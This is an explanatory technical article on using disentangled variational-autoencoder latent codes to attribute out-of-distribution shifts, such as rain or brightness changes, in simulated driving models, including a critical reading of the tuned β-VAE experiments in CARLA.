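# Using Disentangled Latent Factors to Tell Which Condition, Such as Rain or Brightness, Has Shifted for a Driving Model

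## Why a driving system needs to know which condition has changed

Out-of-distribution attribution identifies which property of a scene differs from a machine-learning model's training data. In camera-based driving, that property may be the intensity of the rain, the brightness of the image or the type of road. Out-of-distribution detection, by contrast, flags an unfamiliar image without identifying what changed. One approach to attribution, developed mainly between 2020 and 2024, infers the cause from the compressed code of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them.

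*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a driving model failing when rain or brightness changes. The team used CARLA, a driving simulator, and DAVE-II, NVIDIA's network for turning camera images directly into steering commands. The network learned from two scenes with light and moderate rain (the paper's example scenes have precipitation settings of 22% and 50%). On a straight stretch of road, with rain inside the training range, it steered accurately. At 60% precipitation, its steering drifted from the correct values and the car hit a side wall. In another run, the brightness jumped from 20% to 50% after ten seconds, and the steering was wrong from then on. A few runs on one simulated road can't establish how often such failures happen, but they show that a small step outside the training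 range can be enough to cause one.

Ramakrishna and colleagues argue that if the system can tell that precipitation is the problem, it can switch to a controller that relies on radar or lidar instead of the camera. An alarm that doesn't identify the changed condition gives no basis for that choice. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, illustrate this with a driving model trained only in dry cities, for which rural roads and rain are both new. On a rural road whose hazards nobody has analysed properly, the car should hand control to a human. In rain, it may do better to switch to a more cautious driving model that allows for reduced grip.

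No single response is safest in every case. Handing the wheel to someone who has not been watching the road is dangerous, and Rahiminasab and colleagues prefer the cautious model in rain only when it carries less risk than that handover. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also argues that risks and suitable interventions differ even among changes of the same broad type.

This is an argument about design, which the 2021 experiments did not test. Whatever caused the detector's alarm, the simulated car switched to CARLA's built-in autopilot. That autopilot steers using information hard-coded in the simulator, a fallback no real car has. The experiments can therefore show whether a system identifies the right condition, but not how much safer that knowledge makes the car.

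### What counts as a shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from conditions the training data did not cover. Safety engineers also care about the operational design domain, the conditions for which the makers claim the system is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to have learned it. Similarly, rain may be within the makers' plans but missing from their data, in which case more training images would address the problem. If the rain is heavier than they planned for, they would also have to extend their safety case.

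Researchers usually divide shifts into two kinds. In a covariate shift the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and also that of more rain or fog than the designers expected. In a semantic shift the labels or their meanings change, typically because a new class of object turns up. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, write the distinction in terms of the input X and its label C:

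- covariate shift: P(X) changes, P(C | X) stays the same;
- semantic shift: P(C | X) changes, P(X) stays the same.

The second line is an idealisation, since an unfamiliar animal on the road changes the picture as well as the label. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) offers a more practical test for driving. A case is semantic if one part of the scene is new but the overall appearance is familiar, and covariate if the appearance of the whole image changes.

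Covariate shifts and novel objects can call for different detectors. The same paper treated Cityscapes, a set of street images, as the familiar data and tested how well detectors could distinguish images in the Indian Driving dataset from it. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random OOD input a higher score than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Gaussian mixture model reached 0.998. U3HS, which the paper also uses to find novel objects, reached 0.095, far worse than guessing. Success at finding novel objects is therefore no evidence that a detector will catch changes in rain or brightness, which are covariate shifts.

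A factor is a property of the scene that affects the image, such as rain intensity, brightness or type of road. It is also called a "generative factor" or "feature" in the literature. Attribution means naming the factor or factors responsible for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, and is called "OOD reasoning" in the driving papers.

Ramakrishna and colleagues state the task formally. Let T be the training images, P(T) the distribution they came from, and P_f(T) the distribution of a single factor f among them. For a new image I there are two questions:

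(a) Does I lie outside P(T)?

(b) If it does, for which factor f does the value Label(I, f) lie outside P_f(T)?

In the main CARLA experiments, the training range for both precipitation and brightness was 0 to 50%. For an image with 60% precipitation and no added brightness, the answer to (b) is therefore "precipitation". Labels would make this a trivial comparison, but images on the road don't come with labels, so the difficulty is recovering a substitute for them from the pixels.

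Question (b) can have several answers, as when heavy rain and glare arrive together, or none. If the training set contains rainy days and dry nights and the car meets rain at night, the combination is new but each factor is within its training range, so no single factor counts as shifted under a factor-by-factor definition. There is also no answer when the factor that changed is not on the list. Even a correct answer doesn't establish that the named factor is harmful, because single-factor shifts degrade driving by very different amounts, as *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) found.

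### How a variational autoencoder compresses an image

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, that are trained together.

The encoder takes an image and returns a short code. Each entry in the code is a latent dimension, for which the encoder gives the mean μ and variance σ² of a bell curve. The mean is the image's position along that dimension, and the variance measures how uncertain that position is. Ramakrishna and colleagues used 30 latent dimensions in their CARLA model, so 30 means and 30 variances represented each camera image.

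Next comes a sampling step. For every latent dimension the VAE draws one number z from the bell curve:

z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).

For example, if μ = 1.5, σ = 0.2 and the random draw ε is −0.5, then z is 1.4. Writing z this way puts all the randomness into ε, so z depends smoothly on μ and σ, and ordinary gradient-based training can adjust the encoder through the sampling step. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough when they trained on batches of 100.

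The decoder takes the sampled numbers and tries to rebuild the image. Training adjusts both networks to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + KL divergence of the code from a standard normal distribution.

The reconstruction and KL terms conflict. Reconstruction error falls when the code keeps the information the decoder needs. If rain changes many pixels, it helps to give wet and dry scenes different means in at least one dimension. The KL term penalises this difference, because it is smallest when every dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image, and such a code contains no information about the image. A dimension therefore departs from the standard normal only where this lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the KL penalty.

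### Measuring how far a dimension has moved

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions q and p it is the average, over values drawn from q, of ln q − ln p. When q is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and p is the standard normal, the two averages are

average of ln q = −½ ln(2π) − ½(1 + ln σ²)

average of ln p = −½ ln(2π) − ½(μ² + σ²)

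and subtracting the lower line from the upper gives

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

Kingma and Welling give this result in an appendix. *KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) works through the general case for any two bell curves in any number of dimensions.

For a latent dimension with μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.8, the formula gives ½(0.25 + 0.80 + 0.22 − 1), or about 0.14, so the distribution is close to the standard normal. For μ = 2 and σ² = 0.25, it gives ½(4 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1), or about 2.32.

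The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Muñoz and Ramele point out that the order of the distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. For example, the divergence from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25 to the standard normal is 0.32, but it is 0.81 in the opposite direction.

Ramakrishna and colleagues average this divergence over the latent dimensions they have selected and use the result as their OOD score. The mean is squared, so the score would not change if a dimension jumped from μ = 2 to μ = −2. A small variance raises the score even when the mean is zero. With σ² = 0.01, for example, the divergence is 1.81. An informative dimension may sit well away from the standard normal on ordinary training images, so a high score does not by itself mark an image as unfamiliar. The score has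 to be compared with those of familiar images.

### Why the code and not the likelihood

A more obvious way to use a VAE as a detector is to flag images that are improbable under the model. The negative of the VAE's training loss is a lower bound on an image's log-likelihood. A model that has learned the training distribution well should give familiar images a high likelihood and strange ones a low likelihood, so a threshold could separate them.

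Likelihood can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that several kinds of generative model, including VAEs, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10, the small photographs of animals and vehicles they were trained on. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reports that a VAE's likelihood separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.161. Chance is 0.5, so reversing the likelihood ranking would have separated them fairly well.

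Xiao and colleagues also found that VAEs reconstruct many OOD images surprisingly well, which undermines the other obvious detection method, looking for a large reconstruction error. Their remedy re-tunes the encoder for each test image and measures how much the likelihood improves. This raised the AUROC to 0.876, but it requires an optimisation run for every image, which is awkward in a moving car.

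Newer models still have this problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a continuous normalising flow, a model that maps images to random noise and back without losing information. Its likelihood scored 0.105 on the same pair of datasets. They also altered the CIFAR-10 photographs artificially, which is closer to a change in weather. The AUROC was 0.33 for fog, 0.19 for changed contrast and 0.68 for brightness, and only the brightness score was better than guessing. Likelihood tends to be higher for simple images, such as those with plain backgrounds, which partly explains these results. Fog and low contrast remove detail, so such a model can plausibly assign a higher likelihood to a foggy picture than to a clear one.

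Bomatter and colleagues then ignored the likelihood and tested whether the noise corresponding to each image still looked like draws from a standard normal distribution. The AUROC on house numbers rose to 0.946, and the average over 19 kinds of image corruption rose from 0.59 to 0.85. Fog (0.64) and contrast (0.60) remained the hardest. The result applies to the driving models only by analogy, because a flow's code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, while a VAE's has a few dozen. Still, it suggests that the code can contain evidence of a shift that the likelihood does not reveal.

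Rahiminasab and colleagues cite the likelihood problem as their reason for working with the latent code. Attribution gives a more basic reason to use it, which would hold even if likelihoods worked perfectly. A likelihood is a single number per image. It could fall by the same amount for rain, glare or an unfamiliar road, and you couldn't tell from it which had occurred. The code is more useful here because it has many numbers that can change separately.

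Suppose one latent dimension follows rain and another follows brightness, and the system records how far each moved on the training images. If heavy rain pushes the rain dimension past its recorded range while the brightness dimension stays where it was, the system reports rain. When Ramakrishna and colleagues raised precipitation from 40% to 60% in CARLA, the score from their rain dimension crossed its alarm threshold and the score from their brightness dimension did not. But the two-term loss does not require each condition to have its own dimension, and an ordinary VAE may spread rain over a dozen of them.

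## Why latent dimensions do not line up with rain or brightness by themselves

A code is disentangled when each factor has its own latent dimensions, which don't change when other factors do. VAEs sometimes learn such a code, but training on unlabelled images doesn't guarantee it, and collecting more of the same images doesn't help.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Researchers have not settled on one definition of disentanglement. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives one that suits attribution well because it separates two ways a code can go wrong. Suppose dimension 1 is meant to encode rain, and the decoder generates images from codes.

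- Consistency: while dimension 1 stays fixed, the rain in the decoded image stays fixed, whatever the other dimensions do.
- Restrictiveness: when dimension 1 alone changes, nothing but the rain changes in the decoded image.

Write z₁ for dimension 1 and w for all the others together, with a prime for a fresh random draw. The two conditions are then

average of ‖rain(z₁, w) − rain(z₁, w′)‖² = 0 (consistency)

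average of ‖rest(z₁, w) − rest(z₁′, w)‖² = 0 (restrictiveness)

where "rain" and "rest" are the true rain and the true values of all other factors in the decoded image. Dimension 1 disentangles rain if both hold. Neither implies the other. If dimension 1 controls rain and brightness together, it can be consistent with rain but it is not restricted to it. If dimensions 1 and 2 both add rain to the picture, dimension 1 can be restricted to rain but is not consistent with it.

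An alarm uses only the encoder, so the encoder versions of consistency and restrictiveness matter more here. Encoder consistency means that images with the same amount of rain get the same value in the rain dimension, whatever else differs between them. Without it, a bright road can set off the rain alarm. Encoder restrictiveness means that images differing only in rain get the same values in every other dimension. Without it, heavy rain can set off the brightness alarm.

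### Why a rotated code fits the images equally well

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled images cannot, on their own, identify the disentangled code. For two or more independent factors z with any joint density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. For any decoder that generates images from z, another can take f(z), undo f, and generate the same images with the same probabilities, so the images alone give no grounds for preferring z to f(z).

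Two dimensions are enough to see why. Let r and b be the latent values for rain and brightness, independent and each standard normal. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (r − b)/√2

u₂ = (r + b)/√2

Both u₁ and u₂ have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are again two independent standard normals. If the decoder first converts u₁ and u₂ back into r and b, the images it produces have exactly the same distribution as before.

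If heavy rain shifts r by 3 while b stays the same, only the rain dimension moves in the original code, but both dimensions of the rotated code shift by 3/√2, or about 2.1. A brightness shift of 3 moves the first rotated dimension by −2.1 and the second by 2.1. The KL score squares the mean, so with the variance at 1 it is 2.25 in both dimensions in either case, and the scores cannot be used to tell which condition changed. Someone who knew the angle could rotate the code back, but the angle cannot be recovered from unlabelled images.

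The full proof also covers factors that are not normally distributed. It converts each factor to a standard normal using its cumulative distribution, multiplies the converted factors by a rotation-like matrix with no zero entries, and converts back. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with unlimited data.

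The theorem covers arbitrary data and arbitrary models, though, and a VAE is not arbitrary. Its encoder gives every dimension a separate bell curve and has no way to express that its uncertainty about two dimensions is linked. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, showed that this restriction, together with the sampling noise, pushes the decoder towards directions like those of principal component analysis, a method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, works out the case of a linear decoder. With unrestricted bell curves, any rotation of the code is as good as any other. With separate ones, the best solution is unique except for the order and the signs of the dimensions. (This assumes that the directions carry different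 amounts of variance. The 45-degree example gave rain and brightness equal standing, and there the rotation survives.)

The axes of a trained VAE follow the variation in the pixels, and there is no reason for this variation to match the factors an engineer cares about. Rain usually dulls the picture as well as streaking it, so a direction that captures a lot of pixel variation could easily mix rain with brightness.

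Theorists have since found conditions under which unlabelled data are enough. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) relies on a decoder with an orthogonal Jacobian, so a small step in one latent dimension changes the pixels in a direction perpendicular to the change from any other. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) makes no assumptions about the statistics of the factors and instead assumes that they produce the data through independent mechanisms. Both papers replace labels with an assumption about how images arise. Rain that dims the scene is a problem for at least the orthogonality assumption, because it changes the pixels in some of the same ways as brightness does.

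### What the weight β does

A β-VAE multiplies the KL term of the loss by a weight β. With β = 1 it is an ordinary VAE, and values above 1 penalize information in the code more heavily. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* why this can separate factors. Each latent dimension acts as a noisy channel, and the model can most easily lower the KL term by widening the bell curves and pulling their means together until those of different images overlap. The decoder then sometimes mistakes one image for another. These mistakes add least to the reconstruction error when the two images look alike, so the model gives similar images neighbouring codes.

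That alone would not stop the code from rotating. Burgess and colleagues hypothesized that the dimensions align with the factors because some factors help the reconstruction more than others. The model does better if it encodes an important factor precisely and a minor one loosely. Because the encoder sets a separate variance for each dimension, it can do this only if the two factors occupy different dimensions. Later mathematical work by Rolínek and colleagues and by Allen supports this hypothesis.

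In one simple demonstration, each image showed a single blurred spot on a black canvas, so the only factors that varied were the spot's horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

A tighter code also loses information, in a fairly predictable order. In another experiment, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors of small white shapes and gradually raised the amount of information it could pass on from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats, the model kept only the shape's position. It began to keep size at around 6 nats, the kind of shape was recognisable at 15.4, and its rotation at 23.8. The model first keeps the factors that change the most pixels. A driving model with a high β might therefore keep brightness, which alters the whole image, and discard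 drizzle.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, explain this cost by splitting the average KL term into three parts:

- the information that the code carries about which image it came from;
- the total correlation, which measures how far the latent dimensions depend on one another;
- the distance of each dimension's overall distribution from the standard normal.

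β multiplies all three, so a model that is punished for dependence between dimensions is also punished for knowing anything about the image. Chen and colleagues found that high values of β made the latent variables less useful for this reason, and their own variant puts the extra weight on the total correlation only. This gave a better trade-off in their tests. It can't escape the theorem, however: u₁ and u₂ in the rotated code are independent, so their total correlation is zero as well.

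If β is large enough, the code stops carrying information about the input, a state called posterior collapse, and the KL score is zero in both rain and sunshine. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived an approximate threshold for this. Collapse begins when the decoder's assumed noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. Multiplying the KL term by β affects this threshold in the same way as multiplying the noise variance by β. For their prepared version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the largest eigenvalue was 22.15, so with a noise variance of 1, collapse should begin at a β of about 22.

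The β threshold for collapse depends on the data and their scaling, which is why β = 150 could work for the spot. Collecting more footage does not remove this threshold. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) analysed a minimal VAE in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* and found that collapse is inevitable beyond a certain β, regardless of data set size.

Individual dimensions can also stop carrying information about the input long before the whole code does. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) describes this as common in VAE training and notes that the extra penalties often encourage it. This is harmless if the dimensions that stay active encode the factors of interest, but if none of them encodes rain, no later analysis can recover it from the code.

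### How often unsupervised training succeeded

By 2019 researchers had proposed several relatives of the β-VAE, each with its own extra penalty. In the same paper as the theorem, Locatello and colleagues tested six of these methods on seven data sets. They used six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, training 12,600 models in total. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights.) All the models had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions. The images were simple ones, such as white shapes on plain or patterned backgrounds, toy objects and rendered cars, and the true factors were known for each image.

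The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to recognise the runs that happen to disentangle the factors well. They found no clear relation between disentanglement and the quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error and the KL term. They also tried choosing the settings on a data set with known factors and using them on a new one. The transferred setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials when the disentanglement measure stayed the same, and in 54.9% when the measure changed too.

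The penalties made the sampled codes less correlated across dimensions. But for most methods, the means became more correlated as the penalty grew, and people normally use the means as the representation. The designer of a detector that reads each dimension's mean therefore can't assume that the penalty has separated the dimensions.

These results are from 2019 and concern simple images. In the same year, *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* proposed a way to choose models without labels. But there is little reason to expect unsupervised training to be more dependable on road scenes, which have more factors than toy shapes, many of them unknown.

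### Labels, ranked pairs and match pairing

The theorem applies to learners that see only separate, unlabelled images. It no longer applies when the learner also has a modest amount of information about the factors. Shu and colleagues analyse three forms of this information, which differ in what someone has to know about the footage.

With restricted labelling, images come with the values of some factors, such as the amount of rain in a driving frame. A simulator such as CARLA can supply this value because rain is a setting. On real footage somebody has to measure or estimate it, and Rahiminasab and colleagues consider labelling every image too expensive for complex driving data. However, Locatello's *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that labelling roughly 0.01–0.5% of the data, even imprecisely, was enough to train and select disentangled models on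 seven data sets. If that result carried over to driving, which those data sets can't establish, 100,000 frames would need between 10 and 500 labels.

Rank pairing requires only a judgment of which of two images has more of a factor. A person can often tell which of two frames shows heavier rain without being able to put a number on either. The method works only for factors that have an order, such as rain and brightness, and not for the type of road. Rahiminasab and colleagues add that comparisons become hard to define when several factors change at once.

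Match pairing needs even less labeling. It uses pairs or groups of images that share a factor or differ in it, without requiring the factor's value. Rahiminasab and colleagues sorted CARLA images by rain (low or moderate) and by city (two of the simulator's towns), which gives four groups. Low rain and moderate rain in the same town form a pair of groups that differ only in rain. This requires footage of every combination, so five factors with three levels each would need 243 groups.

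Shu and colleagues proved that if the trained model reproduces the supervised data exactly, applying any of these three forms of supervision to rain makes the rain dimension consistent. Making it restricted to rain also requires pairs in which only rain changed. In practice, models trained for one property often gained the other too. Across 864 models trained on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, each aimed at either consistency or restrictiveness for one factor, the two properties were strongly correlated. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the models' built-in tendencies but leave open why it happens, so it would be unwise to rely on it for safety.

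A simulator can easily produce pairs that differ only in rain by replaying a scene with a different rain setting. On a real road, a second drive along the same street in the rain also brings different traffic, different light and a reflective road surface. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested the effect of such hidden changes. They ran existing pairing methods with the number of changed factors set to one when several had changed, and disentanglement dropped, most of all on the data sets with more factors.

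The method that Locatello, Poole and colleagues propose does not require knowing which factors changed, or how many. For each pair of images, it computes the KL divergence between the two codes in each dimension. It sets a cut-off halfway between the largest and smallest values and treats every dimension below it as unchanged. It then gives both images the same averaged bell curve in each of those dimensions, so only the remaining dimensions can encode what differs. The method did better than the unsupervised ones, and the researchers could select good models by their reconstruction error on the pairs, without labels. In most cases β = 1 worked best, so there is little need to restrict the information in the code once the pairs separate the factors.

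The order of the dimensions is arbitrary, so even if the method gives rain a dimension of its own, somebody still has to find out which one it is before attributing a shift to rain. Rahiminasab and colleagues reject the method for this reason, and because it does worse when many factors change together.

### What partial disentanglement gives up

Rahiminasab and colleagues do not expect full disentanglement on driving images, even with supervision. The latent code may be too small, some factors are unobserved, and a factor like "city" is an abstract label for many visual differences. They aim for partial disentanglement, where the chosen dimensions hold most but not all of the information about rain, or where only some factors have their own dimensions.

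When the dimensions are only partly aligned with the conditions, a high reading on one dimension does not prove that its condition has shifted. Suppose training leaves the code rotated by 15 degrees instead of 45, so that the rain dimension reads 0.97 × rain + 0.26 × brightness, and suppose its alarm goes off at 2. A brightness shift of 3 moves the rain dimension by about 0.8, and the alarm correctly stays off. A brightness shift of 8 moves it by 2.1, and the system reports rain. The rain dimension always picks up some brightness, but this causes a false alarm only when the shift is large, which is when a correct answer is most needed. Comparing dimensions helps, since the brightness dimension would have moved by 7.7, but a system with a separate threshold for each dimension would still report both causes.

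Factors without their own dimension are harder to handle. If the model has dimensions for rain and brightness and the car drives into fog, the fog may register as rain, as brightness, as both or not at all.

### Scoring a code with the mutual information gap

Engineers who accept partial disentanglement need some way to measure how partial it is. Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), which Ramakrishna and colleagues later used to choose the settings of their driving model. Mutual information, written I(z; v), is the amount by which knowing a latent dimension z reduces the uncertainty about a factor v. The entropy H(v) is the uncertainty there was to begin with. For one factor, the gap is

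gap(v) = [ I(best dimension; v) − I(second-best dimension; v) ] / H(v)

and MIG is the average gap over all known factors. It lies between 0 and 1.

This example has two factors, r = ±1 for wet or dry and b = ±1 for bright or dark, with all four combinations equally likely. Each factor then has an entropy of 1 bit. The table gives the information in bits for four possible codes.

| Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Information about rain (dim. 1, dim. 2) | Information about brightness (dim. 1, dim. 2) | MIG |
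|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | b | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| r | r + b | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r − b | r + b | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 2r + b | noise | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The halves arise because r + b determines both factors in half of all images, where it is 2 or −2, but neither factor in the rest, where it is 0. The third row is the 45-degree rotation without its scaling, and its MIG is correctly zero.

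In the last row, a single dimension holds both factors, and each of its four values stands for one combination of rain and brightness. MIG is perfect because no other dimension carries information about either factor, yet a change in brightness moves the "rain" dimension every time. This is a serious weakness because attribution depends on each dimension holding only one factor, and MIG checks only that each factor sits in one dimension. Other measures do check that each dimension holds one factor, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found across more than 14,000 models that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

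MIG also needs images with known factor values, and it depends only on the values in those images. If their rain runs from 0 to 50%, the score contains no information about 60%. An encoder could have a MIG of 1 on these images and still fail in heavier rain. Its rain dimension could rise steadily up to 50% and then level off, so that a downpour gives the same reading as 50% rain and triggers no alarm. Or its brightness dimension could be unaffected by rain up to 50% but start to drift beyond that, because the encoder was never trained to separate brightness from heavier rain.

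## Training first and finding the rain and brightness dimensions afterwards

Ramakrishna and colleagues leave labels out of the training loss. Their 2021 method, the tuned β-VAE, trains many β-VAEs on driving images, then uses labels to pick the one with the highest MIG and to find which of its dimensions respond to rain and which to brightness. The dimension that responds most to a condition becomes the reasoner for that condition, which the car later uses to determine whether the condition caused an alarm.

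Labels for whole scenes are enough to find the rain and brightness dimensions after training, so this approach doesn't need pairs of images that differ only in rain. But the training doesn't ensure that rain has its own dimension.

### Grouping the images

The CARLA training set has 6,000 images from eight scenes of 750 frames each. The model trains on 4,000 of them, and the alarm uses the other 2,000 as a reference set of familiar images. The sun angle and cloud cover stayed fixed, and the car drove on two stretches of road.

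| Scenes | Precipitation | Brightness | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | none |
| 3 | 5%, 40%, 50% | 0% or 10% | rain |
| 3 | 0% or 5% | 9%, 25%, 40% | brightness |

A group, which the paper calls a "partition", is a set of images in which one factor varies more than the others. For larger data sets, Ramakrishna and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to find clusters of images in which only the chosen factor changes, then merge these clusters into a group.

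This is looser than match pairing, because the other factors may vary too. An example precipitation group in the paper combines a scene at 22% precipitation and 9% brightness with another at 50% for both, so brightness changes by 41 points and precipitation by only 28. The groups in the experiment control the other factors better, but the rain scenes used both roads, so a dimension that follows the scenery could also differ between them. No scene combined precipitation of 40% or more with brightness above 10%, so training included no examples of heavy rain in bright light.

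### Searching for β and the size of the code

The designer has to choose β and the number of latent dimensions. Computing the MIG requires a trained model, so each candidate pair of settings costs a training run of up to 100 passes over the images. Bayesian optimisation tries to get by with fewer runs. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far, which gives a predicted MIG and an uncertainty for every untried pair. After a few random trials, the search repeats three steps:

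1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the pairs tried so far.
2. Choose the pair with the largest expected improvement, which is the average of max(0, new MIG − best MIG so far) under the Gaussian process.
3. Train a β-VAE with this pair, compute its MIG and add it to the results.

A pair can have a large expected improvement because its predicted MIG is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. The search ends after 50 trials, or earlier if it selects the same pair three times in a row.

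Ramakrishna and colleagues compared this with grid search and random search, covering 30 to 200 dimensions and β values from 1 to 5.

| Search | Trials | Best pair found at trial | Time | Best MIG | Dimensions, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 360 | 5 | 182 hours | 0.0017 | 30, 1.4 |
| Random | 50 | 40 | 20 hours | 0.00032 | 40, 1.5 |
| Bayesian | up to 50 | 16 | 14 hours | 0.0018 | 30, 1.4 |

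Bayesian optimisation found the same pair as grid search in less than a tenth of the time. Some of its advantage over random search comes from stopping early.

The best code size found, 30, was the smallest the search allowed, so a smaller code might have done better. The search allowed β to range from 1 to 5, but according to the paper, a 30-dimensional code is already uninformative at β = 1.9, so more than three quarters of that range would be useless at that size.

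Each trial also trains only one model, so the ranking could easily change with a different random seed, which had a large effect in the tests by Locatello and colleagues. Two searches agreed on β = 1.4 and 30 dimensions, but probably not independently. The paper lists the same five detector dimensions for both (0, 2, 20, 25 and 29). A VAE's dimensions are numbered arbitrarily, so two models trained from different seeds would almost never match on all five. Both results most likely come from one trained model, or from two runs with the same seed.

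An earlier version of the method had selected the same β and number of dimensions. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues published it as work in progress in 2020, in *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*. They used 4,780 CARLA images that varied in rain, illumination and time of day. For each of nine code sizes between 30 and 1,000, they used random search to look for the β with the lowest training loss, then used the MIG to choose among the shortlisted models. The selected model had β = 1.4 and 30 dimensions, again the smallest size tested, and its MIG was 0.000072. The paper states that one dimension encoded only rain intensity and another only illumination, which is hard to reconcile with an MIG so close to zero.

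### How small a gap of 0.0018 is

The best driving model reached a MIG of 0.0018, out of a possible 1. Each factor has three equally common levels in its group, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A MIG of 0.0018 means the best dimension carried, on average, about 0.003 bits more information about a factor than the second-best dimension.

Models trained on standard test images score far higher. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) compares four methods, whose average MIG was between 0.30 and 0.42 on coloured 3D shapes, between 0.10 and 0.16 on pictures of a robot arm, and between 0.01 and 0.13 on rendered cars. Even the lowest of these averages is about six times the driving figure. That ratio is only a rough comparison, because road scenes are harder and the researchers may have estimated mutual information differently.

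The low MIG score of 0.0018 could be an artefact of the measurement. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that MIG needs roughly 500 samples or more to be trustworthy. Each CARLA group has 2,250 images, but many are nearly identical because the simulated car moved at 0.5 metres per second and took 13 pictures a second, so the 750 frames of a scene cover about 29 metres of road. The same paper shows that MIG falls when the factors are correlated, from about 0.8 with no correlation to about 0.2 with a correlation of 0.99. Since 0.2 is still about a hundred times 0.0018, correlation alone is unlikely to explain the driving result.

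A near-zero MIG does not show what is wrong with a code, because the MIG is zero both for the code rotated by 45 degrees and for a code that contains nothing about rain or brightness. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) analyses how a code loses its information as β grows. In the paper's simplified linear model, where the decoder also learns its own noise level, repeated updates shrink the encoder's response by powers of 1/β. For any β above 1, the information about the factors therefore falls to zero, and the MIG falls with it. In deep networks trained on images, by contrast, the MIG typically peaks at an intermediate β before it collapses.

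The driving model's code must contain some information, since a detector that uses it caught most of the shifted images in the CARLA tests. But the code may have lost much of its information about moderate differences in rain, which were used to compute the MIG. Vu and colleagues propose an extra penalty on reconstruction error, which kept the code informative over a wider range of β on three standard image sets.

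A model can also get a low MIG harmlessly, by spreading a factor over several dimensions without mixing it with any other factor. *From Core to Detail* (2026) describes models that spread each colour evenly over a pair of dimensions. MIG counts this as entanglement and ranks them below three VAEs, while DCI, a score based on every dimension's importance for every factor, ranks one of these models first. Chen and colleagues designed MIG to penalise such spreading because they wanted compact codes. Attribution doesn't need compact codes. If dimensions 2 and 29 both followed only rain, the car could read dimension 2 and ignore dimension 29. A problem arises when rain also changes the dimension that the car reads for brightness.

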